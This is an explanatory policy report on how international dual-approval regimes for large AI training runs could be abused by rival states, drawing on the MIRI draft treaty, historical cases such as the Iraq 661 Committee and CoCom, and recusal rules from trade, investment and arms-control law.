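# Rules against politically motivated denial of AI training approval

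## Dual approval and the ways a rival could block a training run

A training run is the computing process that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. The largest runs occupy much of a company's computing power for months.

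Some proposals for governing AI would require permission before a large training run starts. Under dual approval, the developer needs permission from both its home state's regulator and an international body. The international key is that body's power to give or refuse permission.

A body that can stop a training run because it is dangerous can also stop it for other reasons, and a state with a vote, a reviewer or a veto in that body may well have such reasons if its own developers compete with the applicant. A political denial is a refusal, condition or delay actually motivated by rivalry between states rather than the run's risk. The usual remedies, which come from older bodies of law, are recusal (excluding a person or state from a decision in which it has an interest), equal treatment of applicants from different states, written reasons within a deadline, and appeal to an independent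 panel or to arbitration.

### Why approve a run before it starts

Rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already need a regulator's prior consent, and Belfield suggests that frontier training could eventually need it too. On the gradual path he describes, companies first notify their government of planned runs. Later they submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear plants. Eventually the regulator approves or refuses each run. Regulators would step in before training because people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released, and by then someone may have stolen it.

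Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can predict those with confidence before training, so they use FLOP, which a developer can estimate in advance.

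The national approval covers what a regulator can check at home: the expected capabilities, the security of the data centre and the plans for testing. It does little to reassure other states, which cannot see how carefully the regulator looked and may suspect it of going easy on a national champion. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A state that restrains its own developers therefore wants to know that its rivals restrain theirs. The international approval would be a second review of the same run, for the benefit of everyone outside the home state.

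### What exists in late 2026

No international organisation holds such a key. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Finland and Norway led a joint declaration on AI that more than 30 countries backed. According to the essay *Look to the Skies*, the declaration called for AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control". It also urged countries to work through the UN, build on existing mechanisms and explore whether AI needs a new institution.

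Singapore went further and proposed a framework convention, a treaty that settles aims and institutions first and leaves the hard duties to later protocols. The 1992 UN climate convention, for example, left emission targets to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Singapore and Germany also asked for mandatory testing and incident reporting. These requirements would not by themselves let anyone refuse a training run, but a later protocol could add that power if states agreed.

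The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists the power to enforce rules among unsettled matters. Outside the UN, China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. An article on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog discusses the proposed organization in terms of incident reporting, coordinated enforcement and technology transfer. Only drafts show how an approval power might work.

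### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published the clearest of these drafts in November 2025. Their aim is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do it safely. The draft sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train without oversight.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they need approval and must accept monitoring.
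- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training. For further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the cap is 10²³.

GPT-4 would exceed the upper limit by a factor of twenty. Smaller models would also exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Apart from special exemptions, the approval procedure therefore covers runs well below the 2026 frontier, which lowers the stakes of a political denial. The stakes would be considerably higher under a regime that allowed frontier runs with approval.

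Article IV of the draft, on training, takes a run in the middle band through these steps:

1. The home state reports the planned run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. The agency may ask for "any additional documentation", and it may deny the run if its staff do not get sufficient access to the data.
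2. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the training facility, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
3. Both inspectors must approve in writing before training starts. Either "may withhold approval or require modifications".
4. During the run the agency may monitor progress and demand copies of the model. If it sees worrisome capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it deems the run safe to continue.

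Article III places the agency under an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The Council appoints and can recall the agency's director-general. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the agency's decisions. Either government could therefore block a training run that the agency had found harmless.

If an inspector turns down a training run, the developer has few ways around the decision. The draft bans clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without the agency's authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence.

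Under this arrangement, which is not quite dual approval in the strict sense, an American developer needs approval from both its own government and China's. China can therefore block a training run directly, without going through an international body. A French developer would need approval from two foreign governments, and France would have no veto to use in response if either refused.

As drafted, Article IV does not require the inspectors to give reasons for their decision and sets no deadline for it, though a separate article deals with disputes between the parties. The draft does set a time limit for emergency changes to FLOP thresholds. If the director-general makes such a change, it lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The drafters also foresaw that the agency might grant a "presumption of approval" to activities it considers safe, such as medical technology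 and self-driving vehicles, but ordinary applicants get neither that presumption nor a time limit.

There is a case for leaving the inspectors this free. Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments do not trust each other, and they want each to be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. A state that had to justify every refusal to a third party would be relying on that party's judgement of a risk the state considers existential. The threat of retaliation is also a crude safeguard, because if Chinese inspectors block American runs out of spite, American inspectors can do the same in China. That probably works while both sides have runs they care about. It works badly if one of them would be content with a standstill, and it does not protect developers from third countries.

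### Designs that place the decision elsewhere

LawAI's literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for international AI bodies into seven models. Many of these proposals would give a foreign government no way to block an individual training run.

In Belfield's scheme, the national regulator alone decides whether to approve a training run. An International AI Agency harmonises and monitors the national regimes. A companion agreement puts pressure on states by barring those without a certified regime from importing the advanced chips that frontier training requires. A related design from 2023 would also have an international organisation certify states, while each government regulates its own developers. Under either design, a rival that wanted to do harm would have to challenge a country's certification. This seems harder to do quietly, because the rival would have to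 accuse the whole country of lax regulation. It would also do more damage, since under Belfield's scheme losing certification would cut off chips to every developer in that country.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) reviews the proposals and recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A run could proceed until someone ordered a pause, so an objector would have to act and usually give some reason, whereas the MIRI draft requires written approval, which lets an inspector stop a run by doing nothing.

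*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. A simple blanket cap binds all developers alike and involves no decision about any one of them. Discretion returns once somebody has to grant an exception or decide when to lift the cap.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) combines several of these ideas. Low-risk AI would need no internationally coordinated regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and states would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. The bodies that might run the system include a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and an adjudication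 mechanism for disputes, which could be a starting point for an appeals process.

*Look to the Skies* takes civil aviation as its model. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards and leaves enforcement to national regulators. An AI body that worked the same way could not block anyone's training run, so it would offer little reassurance to a government that fears what a rival's regulator will approve.

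Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both states. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Someone has to check that both states comply, so the agreement also has to cover the checker's independence.

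### Six ways to block a run

Suppose a developer in State A wants to train a large model. State A's regulator has examined the plan and consented. The application now goes to five reviewers at an international body. One of them is from State B, a competitor whose own developers would gain if the run did not happen. Suppose also that the run is acceptably safe, so an honest panel would approve it.

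State B can vote no, but whether that blocks the run depends on the decision rule. If approval needs all five votes, State B's reviewer can stop the run alone. If it needs four, State B must find one ally, and if it needs three, two allies. If State B's government has a veto over the whole body, like the one in the MIRI draft, it can block the run regardless of the vote.

State B can also work through a hostile reviewer. Someone who writes the technical assessment, chooses the tests or briefs the other four reviewers can produce a refusal that looks unanimous, even without casting the deciding vote. A scientist from State C whose laboratory depends on State B's money might serve this purpose as well as one of State B's own citizens.

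A slower method is to keep requesting information. The reviewers ask for the training data, then for its provenance, then for a new risk estimate that takes the answers into account. Each request sounds reasonable, but a clause like the MIRI draft's "any additional documentation" sets no point at which the file is complete. The requests may also show State B how its competitor trains models. States already worry about this kind of exposure. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept third-party access to confidential model weights and training processes.

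State B can block a run even more easily by not answering the application. If a run cannot start without written approval, an unanswered application has the same effect as a refusal, and it leaves the developer no document to challenge. Delay alone also harms the developer. If it has reserved a large share of its chips for a months-long run, it must leave them idle or give them to other work, and a competitor may finish first.

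State B might also shape the criteria. In the MIRI draft, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and each Council member can veto the agency's decisions. With the same powers, State B could keep a method that only State A's developer uses off the list, on seemingly neutral grounds. Unwritten criteria could also help State B block a run. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, complains in *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the US administration, knows what a developer must do to get a frontier model cleared for release. Without a standard, he expects every request to be denied. He is writing about releases and about a government dealing with its own companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 were "lifted within weeks through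 informal negotiations", but a foreign applicant before an international panel would have less to negotiate with.

Finally, State B's reviewer can approve the run but attach impossible conditions. The reviewer might require the developer to prove before training that the model could never help anyone write malicious code, or to cut the run to a tenth of its planned size. Because this is formally an approval, State B can deny that it has blocked anything.

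| Route | Rule meant to close it | Gap the rule leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Vote or veto | Recusal of State B from the case, and no single-state veto over individual runs | State B can put pressure on the reviewers who remain |
| Hostile reviewer | Recusal of anyone with a tie to the competitor state | Money and career ties are harder to trace than nationality |
| Endless information requests | A closed list of documents, and a deadline that keeps running while the developer answers | Reviewers may refuse because they still lack information |
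| Silence | A deadline with a fixed consequence when it passes | Automatic approval could let an unsafe run through |
| Tailored criteria | Published criteria and equal treatment of comparable applicants | A neutral rule can still hit only one developer |
| Impossible conditions | Written reasons that tie each condition to a risk, with a right of appeal | An appeal panel may defer to the reviewers on technical questions |

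The rules depend on one another. If State B loses its veto but has no deadline, its reviewer can stall a training run by not responding. The reviewer may also send a one-line refusal on the last day if the rules set a deadline but don't require reasons.

None of the rules in the table requires proof of State B's motives, and none should, because those motives will usually be mixed. A reviewer from State B may sincerely believe that the run is dangerous and also know that stopping it helps State B. The reviewer may even be right about the danger. The example assumes a safe run to isolate the political problem, but a real panel would not know in advance whether a run was safe.

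### Two bodies of law behind the safeguards

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers treaties on trade in goods, services and intellectual property. A basic duty under these treaties is most-favoured-nation treatment, which means that an advantage a member grants to one country's products must go to like products from every other member. A government that believes another has broken the rules first requests consultations. If these fail, a panel, normally of three people, hears the case and issues a report, which either side can appeal on points of law. If the losing government does not comply, the WTO can authorise trade retaliation against it. The WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked appointments to it for years. Only governments can bring a WTO case, so a company must persuade its government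 to bring one. A panel under an AI agreement could borrow this procedure, but WTO law binds WTO members and would not bind a new international AI body.

Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring its own claim against the host state, without asking its home government for help. The claim goes to an arbitral tribunal, again usually of three people, in a process called investment arbitration. Most investment treaties are between two states, each of which promises to treat the other's investors fairly, not to discriminate against them, and to compensate them if it expropriates their property. A winning investor normally receives money, and tribunals rarely order a state to issue the permit it refused. Damages may be a poor substitute for a developer whose competitor has finished training in the meantime. Investment treaties also fit dual approval poorly, because the developer in State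 A may not have invested anything in State B, and the body that refused the run is not a host state. The AI agreement itself would have to give the developer a claim.

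## Political blocking in earlier approval systems

Governments have had this kind of blocking power before, over goods from diesel locomotives to mainframe computers. States that could stop a transaction alone often did, and one state usually made most of the objections. It is much less clear how often states objected out of rivalry, because they nearly always had a plausible safety or security reason as well.

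### Iraqi contracts at the 661 Committee

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo through Resolution 661 and set up a committee of its own member states, the 661 Committee, to run it. From December 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and buy civilian goods with part of the proceeds, which the UN held in escrow. The purchases needed the committee's consent. The committee worked by consensus, as Katzman explains in *Iraq* (2002), a report for the US Congress, and any member could put a contract on hold. According to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002), these holds could last indefinitely.

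In November 1999, 389 contracts were on hold, and the UN put the value of held contracts at $1.042 billion. Reuters (1999), citing UN lists that diplomats had disclosed, attributed 337 of the holds to the United States alone, 29 to Britain alone and 23 to both. The United States was therefore involved in about 93 per cent of the holds. Iraq complained of 1,015 blocked contracts worth $1.8 billion, but it was counting every contract the committee had not yet approved.

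By May 2001 the value of held contracts had reached some $3.7 billion, according to UN News' *Iraq*. In a single week the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million and held another 24 worth $238.4 million, more than half of that in one electricity contract. Some of the growth reflects a larger programme, but the holds grew faster than Iraqi oil sales. Katzman's figures show sales of about $11 billion in roughly the year to December 1999 and about $18 billion in the year after.

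Members usually said that a contract lacked technical specifications or that the goods were dual-use, meaning civilian items with possible military applications. The US representative asked government agencies whether Iraq could put an item to military use. There was good reason to ask, because UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998 and the 158 UN employees who tracked civilian goods inside the country had no training in weapons inspection. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, says in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) that the United States placed the most holds because it reviewed contracts more thoroughly than any other member.

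Critics believed instead that Washington wanted to keep the sanctions going indefinitely to weaken Saddam Hussein's hold on power. Either motive would have led to many American holds on pumps, generators and trucks, so the number of holds doesn't show which explanation is right. US-led inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, but that doesn't settle the question either, because an official in 2000 could have been honestly mistaken, and the holds may have helped to keep Iraq from rearming.

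The Security Council narrowed the power in stages. From March 2000 the committee drew up lists of goods that no longer needed its review, starting with food and educational supplies and adding medical, agricultural, water, housing and electricity supplies by May 2001. The value of held contracts kept rising during most of this period, presumably because most of the disputed goods were still not on the lists.

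Resolution 1409 of May 2002 limited the committee's review to items on a Goods Review List of dual-use goods. Experts from the UN's weapons inspection commission compared each contract with the list after a technical evaluation that took ten days, according to MEED. Members could also now object to a single item, whereas previously, according to GAO, one suspect part had held up a whole shipment. The committee still decided on listed items, so members could still obstruct, but over a much smaller set of goods.

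Under the Goods Review List, an unlisted pump went through, but under the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques, an unlisted method cannot be used until someone adds it.

The United States, which objected most often, proposed easing the flow of civilian goods because international support for the sanctions was eroding and France, Russia and China were pressing for broader changes. A state may accept limits on its veto if overusing it threatens the whole system, but in this case that took years, and the applicants could do little to speed it up.

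### CoCom and the allies' complaint

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, is a closer match for AI because the objecting state and the applicant could be selling in the same market. The United States and its allies used it to coordinate restrictions on exports of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The members kept a common list of embargoed goods. When a company wanted to sell something on the list, its government could ask CoCom for an exception.

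Any member country could veto the more sensitive exceptions. Tech Insider's 1985 report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* gives the example of mainframes above a certain processing rate, which needed the agreement of all 15 members. The US Defense Department called this rate a "red line" above which sales were effectively banned, while the Commerce Department described it as an informal threshold that triggered closer scrutiny. An exporter whose mainframe was just above it would have had trouble knowing whether to apply.

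The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that CoCom reviewed thousands of requests for exceptions a year and that the United States took the toughest line. Barry Caine, who managed the Eastern European business of the British computer company ICL, estimated that about 90 per cent of objections came from the United States. ICL had an obvious interest in the question, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* also reports that the United States used the veto most often. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington persuaded its partners to allow the Soviet Union no exceptions for items under the general embargo, according to the US National Academies.

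Allies suspected the United States of a commercial motive. The encyclopaedia article *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls* reports their complaint that the United States delayed competitors' deals while approving similar American ones. US companies could also allegedly get around American credit restrictions by exporting through European subsidiaries while French exports waited. This account of the grievance is second-hand, and testing it would require comparing the dates and outcomes of similar American and allied applications.

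The main evidence against the charge is that the United States restricted its own companies more than its allies restricted theirs. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the controls cost US exporters $9.3 billion a year. The controls hurt exporters most in the most advanced technologies, where American products had their greatest advantage. A government using export controls to win sales would probably not have put the heaviest burden on its most competitive products.

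That argument is good but incomplete. American companies that lose a sale because of strict national rules have every reason to want Washington to stop a European rival from making it. A veto could then serve a sincere security policy and also protect US firms from losing business under that policy. The $9.3 billion is therefore evidence against the idea that commerce drove the whole policy, but it is little evidence of the motive for any particular veto.

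Some of the European resentment would have existed without any veto in CoCom. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reported that Europeans objected strongly to US re-export controls, which required American permission when a European company resold goods of US origin. They saw these controls as an intrusion on their sovereignty because they thought their own export controls were adequate.

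Outsiders could not easily check the security case either. The Los Angeles Times described the Defense Department as the sole judge of military risk, and its arguments as usually too technical for policymakers to follow. A trade minister in Paris could struggle to tell a political objection from a sound technical one.

CoCom's unanimity rule had a purpose, since governments might not have joined a body that could outvote them on their own security. CoCom was an informal arrangement among allies, and its decisions did not bind them in international law. A declassified paper in the CIA's archive argues that unanimity strengthened the controls when members agreed on their extent, but let a single country obstruct them when security and trade interests diverged. CoCom closed in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member makes its own licensing decisions and no member can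 veto another's exports.

### Lending by the World Bank and the IMF

A powerful state can still influence an institution's staff after the veto is removed. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are useful cases to study because their staff prepare loans and negotiate the terms, but answer to boards on which the United States has the largest vote.

The economists Axel Dreher and Jan-Egbert Sturm and the political scientist James Vreeland studied whether countries get better treatment while they sit on the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's fifteen members are temporary and serve two-year terms. A lender's major shareholders may want these countries' votes. A country's turn on the Council has little to do with how badly it needs a loan, so if lending changes when it joins, economic need is an unlikely explanation.

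Their *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) used data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. Temporary Council members received more World Bank projects, even after the study accounted for economic and political conditions and lasting differences between countries, but their loans were no larger. *Global Horse Trading* (2009), which covered 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that temporary members were also more likely to take part in IMF programmes.

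*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined up to 314 lending arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. It found that the IMF attached about 30 per cent fewer policy conditions to loans for members of the UN Security Council.

These studies concern favours, so they are only indirect evidence about blocking. They do suggest that staff-run institutions respond to their shareholders' politics even without a formal veto. An AI body that treated a well-connected applicant as leniently as the IMF seems to have treated Council members might approve a dangerous run, a risk that a developer worried about political denial may overlook.

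### Apple and Alibaba in China

The AI case involves a national regulator and a consumer product, so it is not closely comparable to an international body reviewing training runs. Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in 2024. China restricts foreign AI technology, and Apple turned to the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu for models to use there. The features also needed approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

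In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the applications had stalled at the regulator, based on two unnamed people who cited growing geopolitical uncertainties between China and the United States. Christoffel's *China is forcing Apple Intelligence delays as trade war leverage* quotes the passage, but its headline adds a claim the sources did not make, that China was using the delay as leverage. Officials may stall an application because a political dispute makes them nervous, without anyone having decided to use it as leverage. The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war* repeats the Financial Times report, so it does not independently confirm the story.

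The regulator approved Apple's service on 15 July 2026, about thirteen months after that report. The timing fits a political explanation, because Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had joined President Trump's business delegation to Beijing in May (The Straits Times, *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*).

The delay also fits an administrative explanation. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the regulator cleared seven phone services together, including Samsung's and Huawei's, and had never before approved models made specifically for smartphones. Apple and the other companies may all have been waiting for a new category of approval. Apple had also rebuilt its AI system on Google's Gemini models since 2024, which could have given officials more to examine.

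The joint approval was not quite equal treatment. Chinese phone makers had built AI features into their devices well before Apple could, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). But it is hard to show how much the wait harmed Apple, whose iPhone shipments in China grew by 24.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) relays a report that, after July's approval, the industry ministry had issued a further set of permits by October. The planned launch left out the new Siri AI and some image tools, and limited text generation. Developers received a test version on 4 November, and MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that Apple confirmed a public release in December. The delay is well documented, but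 the political explanation for it still depends on the two unnamed sources from 2025.

### Why motive is hard to prove

In Iraq and China, the applicants mostly faced delay, as did companies during the European Union's moratorium on genetically modified crops. Delay makes motive hard to trace, because the strongest evidence on file may be a request for technical specifications.

A plausible security ground makes the problem worse, because honest and hostile reviewers often object to the same things. Suppose an honest reviewer would object to 60 per cent of training runs with some risky feature, and a hostile reviewer to 90 per cent. One objection multiplies the odds that the reviewer is hostile by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Someone who initially saw a 20 per cent chance of hostility should raise it to about 27 per cent. Ten objections in ten independent cases would raise it above 90 per cent.

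Nobody knows how often an honest reviewer would object. Other reviewers are a poor comparison if they look less carefully, which is how GAO explains the high number of American holds. The objecting state may also be the only one with the relevant intelligence, and it can refuse to share it. Even internal documents might not show whether an objection was political if the officials had mixed motives.

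Better evidence comes from comparisons. Caution alone is a weak explanation if a reviewer approves one run and blocks a nearly identical one from a rival state, or drops an objection after a trade deal when the application has not changed. The lending studies make a similar comparison by examining what happens when a country's political value changes for reasons unrelated to its loan application. But they needed decades of data from more than a hundred countries. An international AI body might see only a few frontier runs a year, each with a different design, and a developer with idle chips cannot wait for a pattern to emerge.

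Some critics conclude that governments should not have this power at all. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that vetting AI models before release will probably lead to regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty. He compares this vetting with drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, which he accuses of imposing extra reviews for political reasons. He expects an AI regulator to punish companies the government dislikes.

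The older cases give this worry some support, but they do not show that politics decides most applications. Londoño's main example comes from a system that was formally voluntary. The White House used export controls to impose the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic, even though its executive order disclaimed any licensing regime. A government can therefore block a company without an approval system. Londoño considers this informal arrangement worse in some ways than open licensing, because a regime set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

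## Keeping reviewers from rival states off the case

Motives are hard to prove, so most legal systems exclude people based on facts that anyone can check, such as nationality or a previous job. In a particular case, an AI agreement could take away a rival state's vote on the governing council, its national's seat on the review panel and its access to the application file. Each exclusion is separate, so State B might lose its vote and still have a scientist on the panel, or lose both and still receive a copy of State A's training code.

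### The state's vote

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which is made up of member states, decides disputes between states about the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Article 84 of the treaty, reproduced in ICAO's *Settlement of disputes under Chapter XVIII of the Chicago Convention*, bars a Council member from voting on "any dispute to which it is a party".

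If an AI agreement copied this rule word for word, the rule would not affect State B. An application for a training run has an applicant and a panel, but no opposing party. State B would gain from a refusal, but it is only a member of the body. Trade and investment law have the same limitation, because they also define a conflict of interest by who the parties are. An AI agreement would have to specify which states count as competitors.

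The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 excludes the states directly involved from votes on whether to block an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member state. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, can stop the visit if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), the Council has twelve hours to do so and needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision.

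The Council has 41 members, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2024), so the three-quarters majority needed to stop an inspection is 31 votes. If both states in the case sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, but the threshold stays at 31 because the treaty counts all members. The two excluded states therefore count, in effect, as votes for the inspection. That suits a treaty whose default is to inspect. In a body whose default is to refuse a training run, the same wording would make an excluded State B count as a vote against State A's developer. The AI agreement should instead count only the members entitled to vote.

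The MIRI draft has the opposite default for its challenge inspections, which Scher and colleagues modelled on the chemical weapons treaty. An inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one at its own sites.

An organization's members can also vote a state off its governing body. In 2023, OPCW members removed Russia from the Executive Council for the first time and elected Ukraine to one of the three Eastern European seats then up for election. FDD attributes the result to Western unity and to rules that let strong majorities overcome obstruction. This is a slow and imprecise remedy for political denial, since it affects every case and depends on which states have more support that year.

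### The individual reviewer

The strictest of the older models is Article 8.3 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, which bars citizens of the disputing members from the panel. It also bars citizens of third parties, which are other members that have joined the case because they have an interest in it. The disputing members can agree to waive the rule. Panellists serve as individuals, and governments may not instruct them or try to influence them.

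The third-party rule comes closest to solving the problem State B poses. An AI agreement could let any state comment on an application, provided its nationals then stay off the panel. But State B could say nothing and keep its reviewer on the panel, so the rule would work only if the agreement also defined competitor states.

Investment arbitration has a weaker rule. At the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, most members of a tribunal must be nationals of countries other than the host state and the investor's home state. Article 39 of the ICSID Convention sets this requirement, and Rule 13 in ICSID's *Chapter II* (2024) repeats it. The requirement does not apply if the two sides have agreed on every arbitrator. Rule 13 also stops either side from appointing a national of either state without the other side's agreement. In the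 running example, requiring only a neutral majority would let State B's scientist stay, along with one from State A.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, balances the bench between the two sides. Under Article 31 of its Statute, a judge from one of the disputing states keeps the right to sit. If only one side has a national on the bench, the other may choose an "ad hoc" judge for the case. If neither side has one, each may choose an ad hoc judge. Ad hoc judges vote on equal terms with the other judges.

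This arrangement comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. According to *National Judges and Judges Ad Hoc of the International Court of Justice* (2008), a central question for the jurists who drafted that court's statute in 1920 was whether a party's own national should sit on the case. The great powers insisted on always having a national on the bench, and none suggested it would accept its own judge standing aside. The United States and China might well take the same position on an AI body. The WTO can have stricter rules partly because it assembles a new panel for each dispute, so no government has a seat to give up.

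Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state receives a list of proposed inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them in writing. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the state "may include the reason", so it need not give one. Any inspector it does not reject in that time counts as accepted. It can still object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and the state cannot remove someone from a team once it has been notified of that team's inspection. If a state rejects so many inspectors that it hampers the work, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council. OPCW's text of the treaty also bars nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from challenge inspections.

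Under Article X of the MIRI draft, both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve the team. The agency keeps lists of approved inspectors with the parties' help. The draft applies this rule only to challenge inspections. Joint approval could easily be extended to the American and Chinese inspectors who approve training runs, but a state that wants no review could then reject everyone, and the draft has no equivalent of the Director-General's referral. A 30-day limit with silence counting as consent, as in the chemical weapons treaty, would prevent a state from stalling, but not from rejecting every inspector.

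### How strongly nationality affects votes

The law professor Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo tested the ICJ model in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005). They compared judges' votes since the court opened in 1946 with the similarities between each judge's state and the two parties, including wealth, political system, language, religion, region and military alignment. Judges voted for their own state about 90 per cent of the time. When their own state was not involved, they tended to favour states about as rich as their own. There was weaker evidence that they favoured states with a similar political system or culture, and little or none that they favoured states from the same region or with the same military alignment.

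Judges could side with their own state 90 per cent of the time without being disloyal to the law. Governments pick ad hoc judges, presumably after reading what they have written, so a judge may sincerely hold the legal views that got them chosen. Governments may also avoid cases they expect to lose, but that can't explain the whole pattern. If each side has a national on the bench and each of those judges backs their own state 90 per cent of the time, the two must disagree in at least 80 per cent of cases. Whenever they disagree in a case with one right answer, one of them is wrong.

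In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), the political scientist Erik Voeten found a milder pattern in dissents at the European Court of Human Rights, which deliberately includes the judge elected for the state whose conduct is at issue. He found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments. Judges from formerly socialist countries were, if anything, more likely to find violations by their own governments. Judges differed mainly in how much they deferred to governments in general.

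The two studies cover different kinds of dispute, so neither directly tests the other. Human rights cases usually pit an individual against a government, and other governments seldom have much to gain from the result. ICJ disputes are between governments, which makes them the better comparison for a contested training run. Neither court has to judge the kind of technical question an AI panel would face, and neither study measures whether judges vote *against* their own state's rival when their own state is not a party, as State B's reviewer would be doing.

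Voeten's finding about careers is probably the more useful one for designing a panel. A reviewer on a two-year secondment from State B's science ministry has to return to that ministry afterwards. Judges on the European court used to serve renewable six-year terms, but since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term, so they no longer need their government's support for reappointment. An AI body could also give its permanent reviewers a single, non-renewable term, though they would still need jobs when it ended.

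### One hostile vote out of five

Suppose the safe run in State A needs approval from three of five reviewers. A neutral reviewer wrongly refuses it with probability 0.1, independently of the other reviewers, and a hostile reviewer always refuses.

If five neutral reviewers each err 10 per cent of the time, the panel wrongly refuses only when at least three of them err, which happens 0.9 per cent of the time. If one of the five is hostile, two errors among the other four are enough. The chance that none of the four errs is 0.9⁴, or 65.6 per cent, and the chance that exactly one errs is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2 per cent. The chance of a wrongful denial is therefore 5.2 per cent.

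| Panel | Approvals needed | Chance of wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|
| Five neutral | 3 | 0.9% |
| Four neutral, one hostile | 3 | 5.2% |
| Three neutral, two hostile | 3 | 27.1% |
| Three neutral, one hostile, one who always approves | 3 | 2.8% |
| Four neutral, with the hostile reviewer removed but not replaced | 3 | 5.2% |
| Five neutral, each with a veto | 5 | 41.0% |
| Four neutral, one hostile, each with a veto | 5 | 100% |

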